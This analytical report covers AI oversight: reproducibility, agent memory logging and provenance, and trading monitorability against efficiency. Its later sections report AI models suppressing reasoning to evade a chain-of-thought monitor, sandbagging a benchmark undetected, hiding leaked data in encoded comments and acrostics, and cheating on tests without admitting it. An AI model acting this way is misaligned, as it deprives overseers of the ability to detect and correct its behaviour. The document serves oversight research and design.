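Repeating a chosen run is particularly useful for studying rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 400 runs has a 67 per cent chance of missing it. When the behaviour does appear, researchers with the seed and the server details can recreate that run and study it, instead of paying for perhaps another thousand runs to see it again.

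### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing how likely each output is. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Like batching, this does more computation for each read of the large model's parameters.

In the exact form, the server accepts a proposed token with this probability:

chance of acceptance = the smaller of 1 and (large model's probability / draft model's probability)

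Suppose the large model would write "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent, while the draft model proposes "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. The server accepts "yes" with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so "yes" appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of cases. It always accepts "no", which accounts for another 20 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, it rejects "yes" and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the large model would, here only "no". The final split is 60 to 40, the same as the large model would have produced alone.

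Exact speculative decoding is about the best kind of efficiency change for overseers because it doesn't change the probability of any trace, refusal or admission, whereas a length penalty teaches a model to write different reasoning. Test results from the ordinary version should therefore still apply, unless the developer relaxes the acceptance rule for extra speed, which moves the outputs towards those of the draft model.

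Even the exact form of speculative decoding doesn't guarantee the same text, because checking several tokens together can change the order in which numbers are added. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) compared generating text with tokens handled in batches and with tokens handled one at a time. The two methods would be equivalent with perfect arithmetic, but at 16-bit precision they produced the same output in only 20 of 32 cases. An investigator who wants to repeat a run therefore needs to know whether the server used speculative decoding, and with what settings.

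## Agent memory and reconstructing what an agent did

An agent's behaviour depends on what it has stored from earlier work, so investigators who want to repeat a run have to restore the agent's memory as well as the server settings. Memory saves a great deal of computing, mostly by replacing long records with short notes, but this can remove the only explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

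### The memory cycle

Memory systems differ in their details, but most repeat the same five steps:

1. The software records what happened, including messages, tool calls and their results.
2. A model summarises the record as shorter notes, such as facts, user preferences or lessons.
3. The software stores the notes, often with an index that lets it search them by meaning.
4. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the notes that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt.
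5. The agent revises its notes by correcting, merging or deleting them.

A model with fixed weights knows nothing about an agent's earlier steps unless they are in the prompt. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its history. If it rereads the whole history before every step, then:

tokens read = 2,000 × (100 × 99 / 2) = 9.9 million

If the agent instead keeps the last five steps in full and 2,000 tokens of notes about the rest, it reads at most 12,000 tokens per step, or 1.2 million over 100 steps. The cost falls by less than these figures suggest, because writing the notes also uses tokens and providers often charge less for text they have already processed. But the saving grows with the length of the task. At 200 steps, the agent would read 39.8 million tokens without notes and at most 2.4 million with them.

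Memory also gives an agent continuity between sessions. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that one operator ran for 23 days. By default, each cycle of work began with a memory overview of about 2,000 tokens. The logs behind that overview grew to 41.3 megabytes, roughly 10 million tokens at four characters each, which is far too much to reread before every task. The agent once answered an email by referring to a web chat from that morning, although nobody had told it to connect the two.

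Longer context windows haven't made memory unnecessary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, cites comparisons in which models given the full text were generally more accurate than models given retrieved passages, but cost much more to run. It also cites a test in which even models with million-token windows got worse on very long conversation histories.

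### Five things a rerun needs

An agent's action at any moment depends on five things:

action = f(weights, current input, memory state, tool results, random choices)

The current input includes the standing instructions and anything else the software adds to the prompt, such as the time. Changing any one of the five can change the action, so an exact rerun needs all five.

| Missing item | What may go wrong in the rerun |
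|---|---|
| Weights | A newer version of the model may handle the case differently. |
| Current input | The agent may lack an instruction it had at the time. |
| Memory state | The agent may follow a note it did not have then, or lack one that it did. |
| Tool results | The agent may see today's account balance instead of last month's. |
| Random choices | The agent may take a different option that was also likely. |

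Even with all five, tiny numerical differences between runs can change the output unless the operator controls for them.

Investigators can most easily do without a record of the random choices, because they can still sample repeatedly to see how often the agent takes the action, but sampling can't make up for a missing note.

The rerun has to use the recorded tool results, because an agent that really calls its tools again may send a second payment. Ding and colleagues describe a related problem with restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint. The agent tends to write slightly different requests the second time, so outside services treat them as new and may repeat an action that nobody can undo.

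Memory is harder to restore than the other inputs because the agent keeps changing it:

new memory state = old memory state + additions − deletions, with any merged notes rewritten

An agent's memory may be quite different now from what it was when the agent acted, so investigators need either a copy from that moment or an earlier copy and a record of every change since.

### How a summary can hide the cause

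In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its instructions require a manager's approval for any refund above £50.

- **3 March:** The manager is travelling and writes that refunds up to £200 don't need approval this week. The agent stores the note "Refunds up to £200 do not need approval", leaving out "this week".
- **19 March:** A customer asks for £180. The software retrieves the note, and the agent pays without asking anyone. The claim turns out to be fraudulent.
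- **31 March:** To save space, the agent merges 60 notes about refunds into two sentences: "Most refunds are routine. Larger ones need a manager's approval." The software deletes the originals.
- **10 April:** The shop discovers the fraud and wants to know why the agent paid.

The investigators rerun the customer's request with the agent's current memory. Suppose the agent would have paid without approval in 95 of 100 runs with the original note, but does so in only 4 of 100 with the summary. The investigators would probably conclude that the payment was a rare lapse, or that the model sometimes ignores its instructions. They might then retrain or replace the model, even though the agent paid because the original note was missing two words.

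If they still had the note, they could run the request with and without it and compare the results. They could then trace the note to the manager's message and find the mistake. To do this, they would need the contents of memory on 19 March, a list of the notes the software put in the prompt, and the source of each note.

A summary that avoids this problem would be hard to write, because on 31 March nobody knew which of the 60 notes would matter. But the shop could have moved the originals to an archive instead of deleting them. The agent would have worked from the same two sentences and cost the same to run, and the investigators could have restored the old memory.

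### How rarely memory systems keep these records

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory by topic. Of these, 269 (62 per cent) covered retrieval, but only 153 (35 per cent) covered provenance, meaning where an entry came from and how it has changed. Another topic, auditing how an agent used its memory, appeared in 88 (20 per cent), and 27 (6 per cent) covered rollback, or undoing the effects of a bad entry. None reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes.

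These figures count research works, not products, and a work can discuss provenance without building a system that records it for every entry. The actual gap may be even wider, because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on auditing, deletion and rollback. But it has been narrowing, as the share of works that covered forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

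The survey also proposes that each memory entry include its content, a time, a source, a permission, limits on who may use it and for what, and a link to the decisions it influenced. Most systems represent only the content explicitly. Summarising makes this worse, because a model can merge many notes with known sources into one that has none. Tests of tool-using agents usually check whether the agent completed its task correctly, and Ding and colleagues found none that scored whether an action left a link back to the memory entries that influenced it.

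A list of retrieved notes still doesn't fully explain an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. The shop's note influenced the refund but didn't support it, since the permission had expired. Investigators need the manager's original message to learn this. Retrieving a note also doesn't prove that it influenced the action, because an agent can ignore a note in its prompt. The most direct way to check is to rerun the step without the note, which again requires the old memory.

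*From Agent Traces to Trust* reviews 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and finds no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to action. It also finds few reports of logs protected against tampering. The review may have missed some works because it started from 15 chosen ones and followed their citations, but both surveys found the same weakness using different methods.

### Errors that come back through memory

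Poor records also make it harder to remove a mistake from an agent's memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can survive the deletion of the note that introduced it. Suppose a household robot stores the rule "look for mugs in the fridge first". It follows the rule and wastes several steps before finding a mug on the shelf, but the task still counts as a success. When the robot later draws lessons from its successes, it sees a search that began at the fridge and writes a similar rule. Deleting the original rule removes neither the new one nor the record that led to it.

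The researchers tested several memory designs with three open models on three sets of simulated tasks: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and task set, and the average number of model calls per task.

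| What the agent keeps | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | not compared |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Rules and summaries drawn from them | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% | 9.3 |

The paper's title is a little misleading, since every memory design did better on average than no memory. Adding stored rules to the raw records hurt performance.

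The best design, called Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and chooses how to use them for each new task. It can show the agent some similar past attempts directly, or have a model turn them into fresh guidance, which the software discards afterwards. This only slightly reduces the number of model calls, which is an imperfect measure of cost because calls vary in length. A low number of calls can also mean that the agent failed early.

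Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in more than what it throws away, so the researchers also ran a closer comparison in which agents wrote guidance in the same way but either stored or discarded it:

| Model and tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
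| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding helped in all four cases, though much more for the weaker model.

This is good evidence that stored guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence that flawed rules lead to more flawed rules. To test the second claim, the researchers flagged a rule if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often when it retrieved that rule than when it didn't. In most of the six settings examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, the agent may retrieve certain families of rules on harder tasks, which could get those rules flagged even if they did no harm. The results also don't include the number of rules in each group, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

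When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the agent stored it, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

The most successful design keeps the original records, which is encouraging for overseers, but it discards old guidance that helped steer the agent. The agent performs better without this guidance, but an investigator may need it, so a developer could save a copy in a log that the agent never reads.

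### What makes memory useful evidence

Written memory could show overseers things about an agent that a single reasoning trace doesn't. While its weights stay fixed, an agent can carry information between sessions only if it or its software stores that information. A plan that lasts for weeks must therefore leave some record outside the model, much as a long calculation has to pass through the written chain of thought. If the memory is stored as plain text, an overseer can read it, correct it, or change an entry to test whether the agent's behaviour changes.

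This works only if the overseer can see every place where the agent might leave information. An agent with access to email or shared files can leave itself a message there. Some research systems store memory in forms that people can't read. Ding and colleagues describe agents that write what they learn into small sets of additional weights, and others that retrieve a model's earlier hidden states. An overseer can't look up a single fact stored in weights, delete it, or trace its source.

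An agent's readable notes can be wrong. If an agent writes "the manager approved this", the note proves only that the agent wrote it. The software running the agent should keep its own record of messages, tool calls and approvals, and attach the source and time to each entry. It should also log which entries it put into each prompt. Neither the agent nor anyone with an interest in the outcome should be able to alter these records.

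In Brady's system, a model writes a narrative of what worked and what failed after each cycle, and the software separately logs the model calls, tool calls and safety decisions. An investigator can use the narrative to find the relevant part of the log, but should rely on the log to establish what happened.

Even a perfectly preserved software log can attribute a message to the wrong source. During the trial, the agent noticed odd patterns in its conversations and worked out that its sub-agents, which handle parts of a task, could insert messages into the channel meant for the operator. The agent reported that its monitoring data hadn't revealed this because the replies arrived as normal user input. Brady confirmed the flaw and replaced the tool responsible.

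### Append-only logs

Springdrift's main safeguard is that its software adds to its ten memory stores but doesn't change or delete old entries in normal operation. If a fact changes, the software adds a new entry. It works out the current state of memory by going through the entries in order, so an investigator can do the same up to any date to see what the agent knew then. In the refund example, the 60 notes would still be on disk after the merge.

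Brady reconstructs one 56-second cycle from the logs, including its six model calls, five tool calls, safety checks and token counts. This establishes what happened without rerunning the cycle, which used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model whose weights Brady doesn't have. If the provider withdraws a model, its users can still read the history of a decision but can no longer rerun it.

A rerun would also have to set the clock back. Springdrift gives each stored fact a confidence score that halves every 30 days by default:

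current confidence = original confidence × 2^(−days / 30)

A fact's score that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. Investigators who restored the right entries but used today's date would give the agent lower scores than it had when it acted.

The evidence comes from one agent with one operator. Brady didn't test whether an independent investigator could find the cause of a failure, or how the system performs once its logs have grown for years.

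### Version control

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) stores an agent's reasoning and lessons in git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. The software saves each step it scores in a commit, a snapshot that links to the one before. Git identifies every commit by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents and links. An investigator can open any commit, compare two versions of a note line by line, or search the history for when a phrase such as "this week" disappeared.

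Git can also reveal contradictions between agents' memories. When Shekar and colleagues merged the memories of two agents and planted five contradictory lessons, git reported all five as conflicts. Simply joining the two memories kept all five contradictions without any warning. But git detects them only if the developer keeps one file per topic. If each lesson has its own file, named after its contents, git keeps both contradictory lessons without reporting a conflict.

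They also tested whether memory makes a model more accurate on new problems, and found no reliable gain from git or any other store. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 500 maths problems after retrieving worked examples from a collection of 2,000 others:

| Method | Accuracy | Difference from no memory (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 66.6% | |
| Git | 65.8% | −0.8 points (−4.2 to +2.4) |
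| Text file | 66.8% | +0.2 points (−2.6 to +3.2) |
| Search by meaning | 68.2% | +1.6 points (−1.4 to +4.6) |
| No memory, most common of five answers | 70.0% | +3.4 points (+0.6 to +6.2) |

In an earlier test on 40 science questions, git led by 15 points. The researchers repeated the test with 98 questions before drawing a conclusion, and the lead shrank to 1 point.

Memory did help when the stored example was almost identical to the new problem, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 22.5 to 28.5. An example that used the same method with different numbers helped neither model. This difference may explain why memory was more useful in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, where the agents faced the same types of task repeatedly. The null result also doesn't cover the largest models or memories that contain full reasoning traces.

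The reason to use git is therefore its value as a record. Using it did not measurably reduce accuracy, so a developer can have an inspectable history without accepting a less capable agent.

### Checking the record as a whole

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five dimensions for judging whether people can audit an agent after the fact. Applied to the refund, they would work like this:

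| Dimension | Question about the refund |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Does the record include the payment, with its amount and recipient? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Does it include earlier attempts, blocked requests and approvals? |
| Policy checkability | Does it contain enough to decide whether the payment broke the approval rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | Does it connect the payment to the people and software behind it? |
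| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the record without detection? |

A single field missing from the log can make the third question unanswerable. If the shop never records approvals, no one can tell which payments broke the rule, even with a complete list of them.

The dimensions focus on actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. A developer who applies them to an agent with memory should treat each memory read and write as an action too. Otherwise the shop's record of the payment could be thorough but omit the note that led to it.

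Nian and colleagues also rank protection against tampering. Level 0 provides no protection, and level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

On this scale, git's linked commits reach level 2, and signed commits would reach level 3. The owner of a repository can still rewrite the whole history, so an auditor should keep a separate copy of at least the latest hash. Springdrift's files alone are weaker because they are protected only if the software follows its own rule. Its regular git backups add protection from the time of each backup.

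When logs are missing, investigators can sometimes recover a little information from the output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text. After the researchers removed every agent's name, the signal still identified the right agent 21 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. In the refund case, this could help show which agent wrote a message, but not which note it had read.

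### What it costs to keep the evidence

The measured storage requirements are small. At Springdrift's average of 1.8 megabytes a day, one agent would produce about 0.66 gigabytes of logs a year and 10,000 such agents about 6.6 terabytes, though busier agents would produce more. In GitOfThoughts, 40 lessons took up 191 kilobytes in git, compared with 69 kilobytes in a text file and 656 kilobytes in a store that searches by meaning.

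The added delay is also small compared with a model call, which often takes seconds. Git took about 15 milliseconds to write a lesson and 48 to search for one. Nian and colleagues report that a program that checks each tool call and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At that rate, the 3,797 tool calls that Brady's agent made in 23 days would add about half a minute in total. Nian and colleagues measured the delay with their own software, and they haven't yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed agent.

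Privacy is the more serious obstacle. A full log may contain customers' messages, addresses and payment details, and data protection law can require a company to limit the data it collects or to delete data on request. Ding and colleagues point out that a log that nobody may edit conflicts with a request to be forgotten. Even after the original message is deleted, its contents may survive in summaries, search indexes and lessons. The links between entries that help an investigator find the source of an error would also help the company find these copies.

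A company can encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion. The log would keep its order and hashes, but nobody could read that customer's entries again. If the deleted material affected an action, investigators could no longer replay that action exactly. The company can reduce this conflict by keeping full records for a fixed period and restricting who may open them, but it can't promise both permanent replay and complete deletion.

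### Designs that keep both continuity and replay

A developer can preserve both an agent's continuity and its history by separating the memory the agent reads from the record investigators use. The agent's memory can then be short and change often, because the record keeps the originals.

| Design | Can investigators restore past memory? | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that replace the originals | No | The original notes and their sources |
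| Anti-Persistence | Yes, if the records carry dates | The temporary guidance given to the agent |
| Springdrift | Yes, by going through the log up to a chosen time | The weights of commercial models |
| GitOfThoughts | Yes, by opening an earlier commit | Proof that nobody rewrote the history, unless someone holds an outside copy |

Springdrift and GitOfThoughts come closest to offering both, but restoring the memory is not enough for a rerun. The operator also has to save the exact prompt, the tool results and the random seed, and keep the model available. The operator can store the weights of an open model, but only the provider can keep an old version of a commercial model running.

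A developer can test the whole arrangement by planting a harmless note that changes one of the agent's decisions, then waiting until the agent has merged it into a summary. Someone who doesn't know about the note should then try to find out why the agent made that decision.

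## Whether one means of oversight can be exchanged for another

A developer who has measured how an efficiency change affects oversight still has to decide whether to release the changed model. The decision is easy if the change improves every means of oversight. But many changes weaken one means of oversight while strengthening another or saving money, so the developer needs a rule for weighing the loss against the gain.

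### Three rules for comparing variants

The comparison starts with a table that gives each model variant's cost and its score on each means of oversight. In this invented example, costs are in dollars per million tokens and scores run from 0 to 100.

| Variant | Cost | Readable reasoning | Readable internals | Valid tests | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $10 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
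| Rebuilt | $12 | 75 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Trimmed | $6 | 65 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Silent | $4 | 5 | 85 | 90 | 90 |

One variant *dominates* another if it is at least as good on everything, including cost, and better on something. Current dominates Rebuilt because it is cheaper, its reasoning is easier to read, and the other scores are equal. The developer can therefore drop Rebuilt without deciding how much any affordance matters, but can't use dominance to rank the remaining three, because each is better than each of the other two on something.

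A *weighted sum* can rank them all. The developer gives each affordance a weight, adds up the weighted scores and subtracts something for cost:

value = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃ + w₄ × s₄ − k × cost

Here each s is a score, each w is its weight, and k is the number of points a dollar is worth. With every weight at 0.25 and k at 2, the values are:

- Current: 75 − 20 = 55
- Trimmed: 70 − 12 = 58
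- Silent: 67.5 − 8 = 59.5

Silent has the highest total score, although hardly anyone could follow its reasoning. Compared with Current, it loses 18.75 points for reasoning but gains 11.25 for internals and reproducibility and 12 for its lower cost. These weights make a dollar worth eight points of readable reasoning whether the score falls from 80 to 72 or from 8 to 0, but the second drop may matter far more to an overseer.

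Weighting reasoning more heavily makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. With a weight of 0.4 for reasoning and 0.2 for the rest, Trimmed beats Silent by 57 to 47. A nearly free variant with perfect scores on everything except reasoning would still win.

A *minimum level* does prevent it. If the developer rejects any variant that scores below 40 on any affordance, Silent is excluded and Trimmed has the highest value of the remaining variants. However, under this rule the developer would accept a variant that scores 41 on every affordance and reject one that scores 39 on one affordance and 95 on the others.

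Scores near the minimum also need to be measured on more test cases. Suppose the minimum is catching 40 per cent of planted violations, and a monitor catches 45 out of 100. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the true rate could easily be below 40 per cent. If the monitor catches 180 out of 400, the rate is the same but the margin is about 5 points, so the monitor only just passes.

The three rules work best in sequence. The developer can first drop dominated variants, then reject any that fall below a minimum, and then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. But all three rules treat each means of oversight separately, which can mislead the developer when two monitors check for the same violations.

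### Why overlap matters

Suppose variant A writes out its reasoning, while variant B does more of it internally, where a probe can read it. Each has two monitors:

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor catches | 80% | 50% |
| Probe catches | 60% | 80% |
| Both miss, if misses are independent | 20% × 40% = 8% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| Both miss, if the weaker monitor catches only what the stronger one does | 20% | 20% |

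If misses are independent, A is slightly safer. If the weaker monitor adds nothing, the variants are equally safe. In general:

share both miss = share the stronger monitor misses × share of those the weaker one also misses

The stronger monitor misses 20 per cent of violations in both variants, so the comparison depends on how many of those the weaker one catches. If A's probe catches 25 per cent of them and B's reasoning monitor catches 70 per cent, A misses 15 per cent of all violations and B misses 6 per cent, even though A's two scores add up to more.

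The separate scores are compatible with all these outcomes, so to find out which is true, the developer has to run both monitors on the same planted violations and count those that neither catches. A few hundred violations would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 8 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but distinguishing 8 per cent from 10 per cent would take more than 1,600 for each variant.

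In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a second source of evidence made up for gaps in the first in one case but not in another. In the first case, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted service that was outside its assignment. When the prompt mentioned a monitor that could see only its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks. That monitor's detection rate fell well below the 100 per cent it had reached when the prompt didn't mention it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack, because the actions were incriminating in themselves.

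The second case was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a software engineering benchmark and avoid detection. The reasoning monitor caught none of it. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also has access to the model's actions, caught 2.1 per cent. A deliberate mistake in code can look like an accidental one, so the actions add little when the reasoning doesn't reveal the intent.

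A model's actions can replace its reasoning as evidence of a destructive attack but not of sandbagging. A single estimate of how well one substitutes for the other would therefore be wrong for at least one of these purposes.

Two weak checks can also fail on the same runs. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated in some of them. According to Help Net Security, when models that had cheated were asked about it, they both admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time, and some wrote barely any reasoning for the step where they cheated. If the runs without an admission are mostly those with little written reasoning, asking the model adds little to reading its reasoning.

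Giving a monitor more evidence can make it worse. In an AISI test covered by Exame, the monitor missed 19 per cent of violations without the model's reasoning and 51 per cent with it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that more access generally improved detection, so this result may be unusual. A developer can guard against it by running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and raising an alarm if either flags something. In AISI's test, such a pair would have missed at most 19 per cent of violations, though it would probably have raised more false alarms.

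Few researchers have directly measured which monitoring methods tend to fail together. Taylor lists this among the research directions most worth pursuing.

### The case for stating the trade-off

Developers make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A company that turns on ordinary batching accepts less repeatable output, and one that adds a length penalty gives up whatever disclosures the penalty removes. AISI points out that many of the properties oversight depends on aren't routinely tracked, so some could disappear without anyone noticing.

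The main advantage of a written trade-off is that someone can check it. In the example above, the developer of variant B could write that it accepts a weaker reasoning monitor because the two monitors together will miss no more than 10 per cent of violations. An auditor could later test that claim by planting violations and counting the misses, but could not test a statement as vague as "the model remains adequately monitorable".

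Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a test of whether models can control their reasoning text and concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. In September, Astra did far better on the test. Because the test and the conclusion were both public, outsiders could see that the conclusion needed to be re-examined.

The episode also shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. Taylor recommends forecasting in risk assessments whether the properties they rely on will last, so that safety arguments don't become invalid without anyone noticing. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison for each new model.

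The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* argues more modestly that most policies to protect readable reasoning have complicated trade-offs, but that measuring monitorability and using the results in training and release decisions has no significant downside. That seems right about measuring, but using the results is riskier, because a bad rule can make a poor decision look rigorous.

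### Objections to explicit trading

The most obvious problem is that the scores are incomplete. The proxies used by Emmons and colleagues, for instance, measure only two aspects of monitorability: legibility and coverage. A weighted sum in effect gives zero weight to anything nobody has measured.

Even an accurate score may not show how much harm a monitor will prevent. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily retry the step. A monitor that does well in ordinary tests may fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

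The best reply is that informal judgement has the same gaps and makes them harder to see. A developer can list unmeasured properties alongside the scores and refuse to count a missing measurement as a pass. It can also plant violations and count how many get past every monitor, a test of the whole system that depends less on any one proxy.

A monitor can also score better because the model is worse at hiding what it did. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. The action monitor scored better on Astra only for this reason. The better score should not be counted as compensation for less readable reasoning, since a more skilful successor could easily reverse it.

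Models may also learn to game the scores. When OpenAI asked Astra to be more or less monitorable on a set of coding tasks, Astra could lower the monitor's detection rate but not raise it. The ability to lower the rate is enough to mislead testers, because a model could reason openly during the test and hide more afterwards.

Developers can unintentionally distort a score by training the model until the score improves. Taylor proposes keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. These sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. This limits the damage from training, but a model may still recognise when it is being tested, so developers also need checks on real use.

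Another objection is that affordances serve different purposes. Repeatable output helps an investigator after an incident but doesn't help anyone detect it as it happens. A developer can deal with this by comparing variants separately for audits, live monitoring and investigations. A gain in repeatability could then make up for some other loss to investigators, but not for a weaker live monitor. The sandbagging results suggest dividing live monitoring further, by the kind of violation.

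A capable model might also shift to the kind of misbehaviour that monitors catch least often. Suppose monitors catch 95 per cent of destructive acts and 5 per cent of sandbagging, and the two are equally common. The average detection rate is 50 per cent. If the model learns to sandbag instead of acting destructively, the rate falls to 5 per cent, even though the monitors have not changed.

Developers can have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, test each route separately, and can set a minimum score for each. They don't have to assume the worst in every case. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its coding work to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and the average score is a reasonable guide to how much of that its monitors catch. The lowest score matters more when a model might be trying to avoid detection.

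The remaining objection is that some lost evidence can't be recovered, so no amount of other oversight can make up for losing it. This is a good reason to treat such losses differently from others.

### Losses with a repair price

If a developer can repair a loss, it can treat the repair as part of the cost of the change:

true saving = saving from the change − cost of the repair − cost of checking it

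Suppose quantization saves $100,000 a month but makes the probes unreliable. Refitting the probes and remeasuring their accuracy costs $30,000 once, which the first month's saving covers. Or suppose a new batching method saves $50,000 a month, but making its outputs repeatable adds 17 per cent to a $200,000 monthly bill. That repair costs $34,000 a month and reduces the saving to $16,000. If the repairs work, the affordances return to about their old scores, and the developer doesn't need to decide how much oversight to give up for each dollar saved.

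No such calculation works for evidence the model never produced. If an agent follows a bad instruction without mentioning it in its reasoning, no later spending can create the missing record. The developer can go back to the old model, but that helps only with future runs. The size of the loss depends on how long this takes:

runs without the evidence = runs per day × days until the developer reverses the change

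A developer that has 100,000 runs a day and reverses the change after 30 days is left with 3 million runs it can't fully investigate. If it had released the change to only 1 per cent of its traffic, it would have 30,000 such runs.

Many losses fall between these two cases, because the developer can repair them later only if it saves something now.

| Loss | Possible repair | What the developer has to keep |
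|---|---|---|
| Probes misread a quantized copy | Refit or realign them | Labelled examples, or the original model's activations |
| Batching changes the output | Batch-invariant computation, or an exact replay of past runs | For a replay, the server settings and group sizes |
| An agent merges or deletes its notes | Restore the old notes | An append-only log |
| The model reasons internally | Recompute its activations, if someone can interpret them | The full text and the exact weights |
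| The model leaves out a disclosure | None for past runs | Nothing would be enough |

The developer should therefore start saving what a repair would need before it releases the change, even if it puts off the repair itself.

This distinction can reverse a decision. Suppose two variants both score 45 on an affordance where the current model scores 80. The first scores lower because the probes no longer fit, and the second because the model has stopped writing down part of its reasoning. A weighted sum treats the two losses as equal, but refitting the probes would bring the first variant back to about 80 at slight extra expense. The developer has to judge the second variant at 45, compare that score with the required minimum, and test the variant before a wide release.

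Developers can sometimes use more computation to get more evidence in future. One way is to run a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". This is the closest thing here to a published exchange rate between computation and monitorability, but a developer still has to decide how much extra computation it is willing to use.

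OpenAI also found that asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning about them can improve detection. This is at best a partial solution, because AISI's cheating tests suggest that models often don't admit what they did.

### What the main proposals recommend

The paper by Korbak and colleagues came out in July 2025, with around 40 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations. It asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train or release a model. It gives three examples of such decisions:

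- A developer considers an architecture that doesn't produce monitorable reasoning. If it goes ahead and releases the model, it should explain the decision in the system card.
- Monitorability falls during training, so the developer uses an earlier version of the model.
- Supervising the reasoning directly makes the model much better aligned but slightly harder to monitor, and the developer decides that this is worth it.

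In the third example, Korbak and colleagues openly accept a trade. They warn that strictly committing to preserve readable reasoning in its present form could rule out better safety methods. But they don't say how large an improvement would justify a given loss, and they consider it unclear how much monitorability is enough in a particular setting. They recommend several layers of monitoring, which they hope won't fail in the same cases.

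*Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, emphasizes preservation more. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and combined their views with a literature review. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse and concluded that it probably will unless developers act.

The report rates each of these changes by likelihood and severity. It reserves the highest severity for those that would substantially undermine a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback, a criterion close to the distinction between repairable and unrecoverable losses. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and apply to the period before AI fully automates AI research.

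Taylor and colleagues recommend using a varied set of oversight methods, keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and recording logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. They describe monitoring of actions as a floor for oversight, a basic level that remains when other evidence disappears. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions and using controls such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

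The two documents are compatible, since Taylor and colleagues also don't demand that developers preserve every affordance regardless of the trade-offs. *Loss of Oversight* gives more practical advice on what to preserve, while Korbak and colleagues are clearer that a developer may sometimes have good reason to give something up, though neither document provides a formula for deciding when.

### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

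OpenAI had to make such a decision in September 2026. It released Astra although its tests had shown a substantial fall in how much monitors could learn from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two main reasons for thinking the release was safe enough in this respect: Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI was extending misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

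Better behaviour can make up for weaker monitoring, but it isn't a form of oversight. It reduces the number of violations, while monitoring determines how many of them go unnoticed:

undetected violations = violations × share missed

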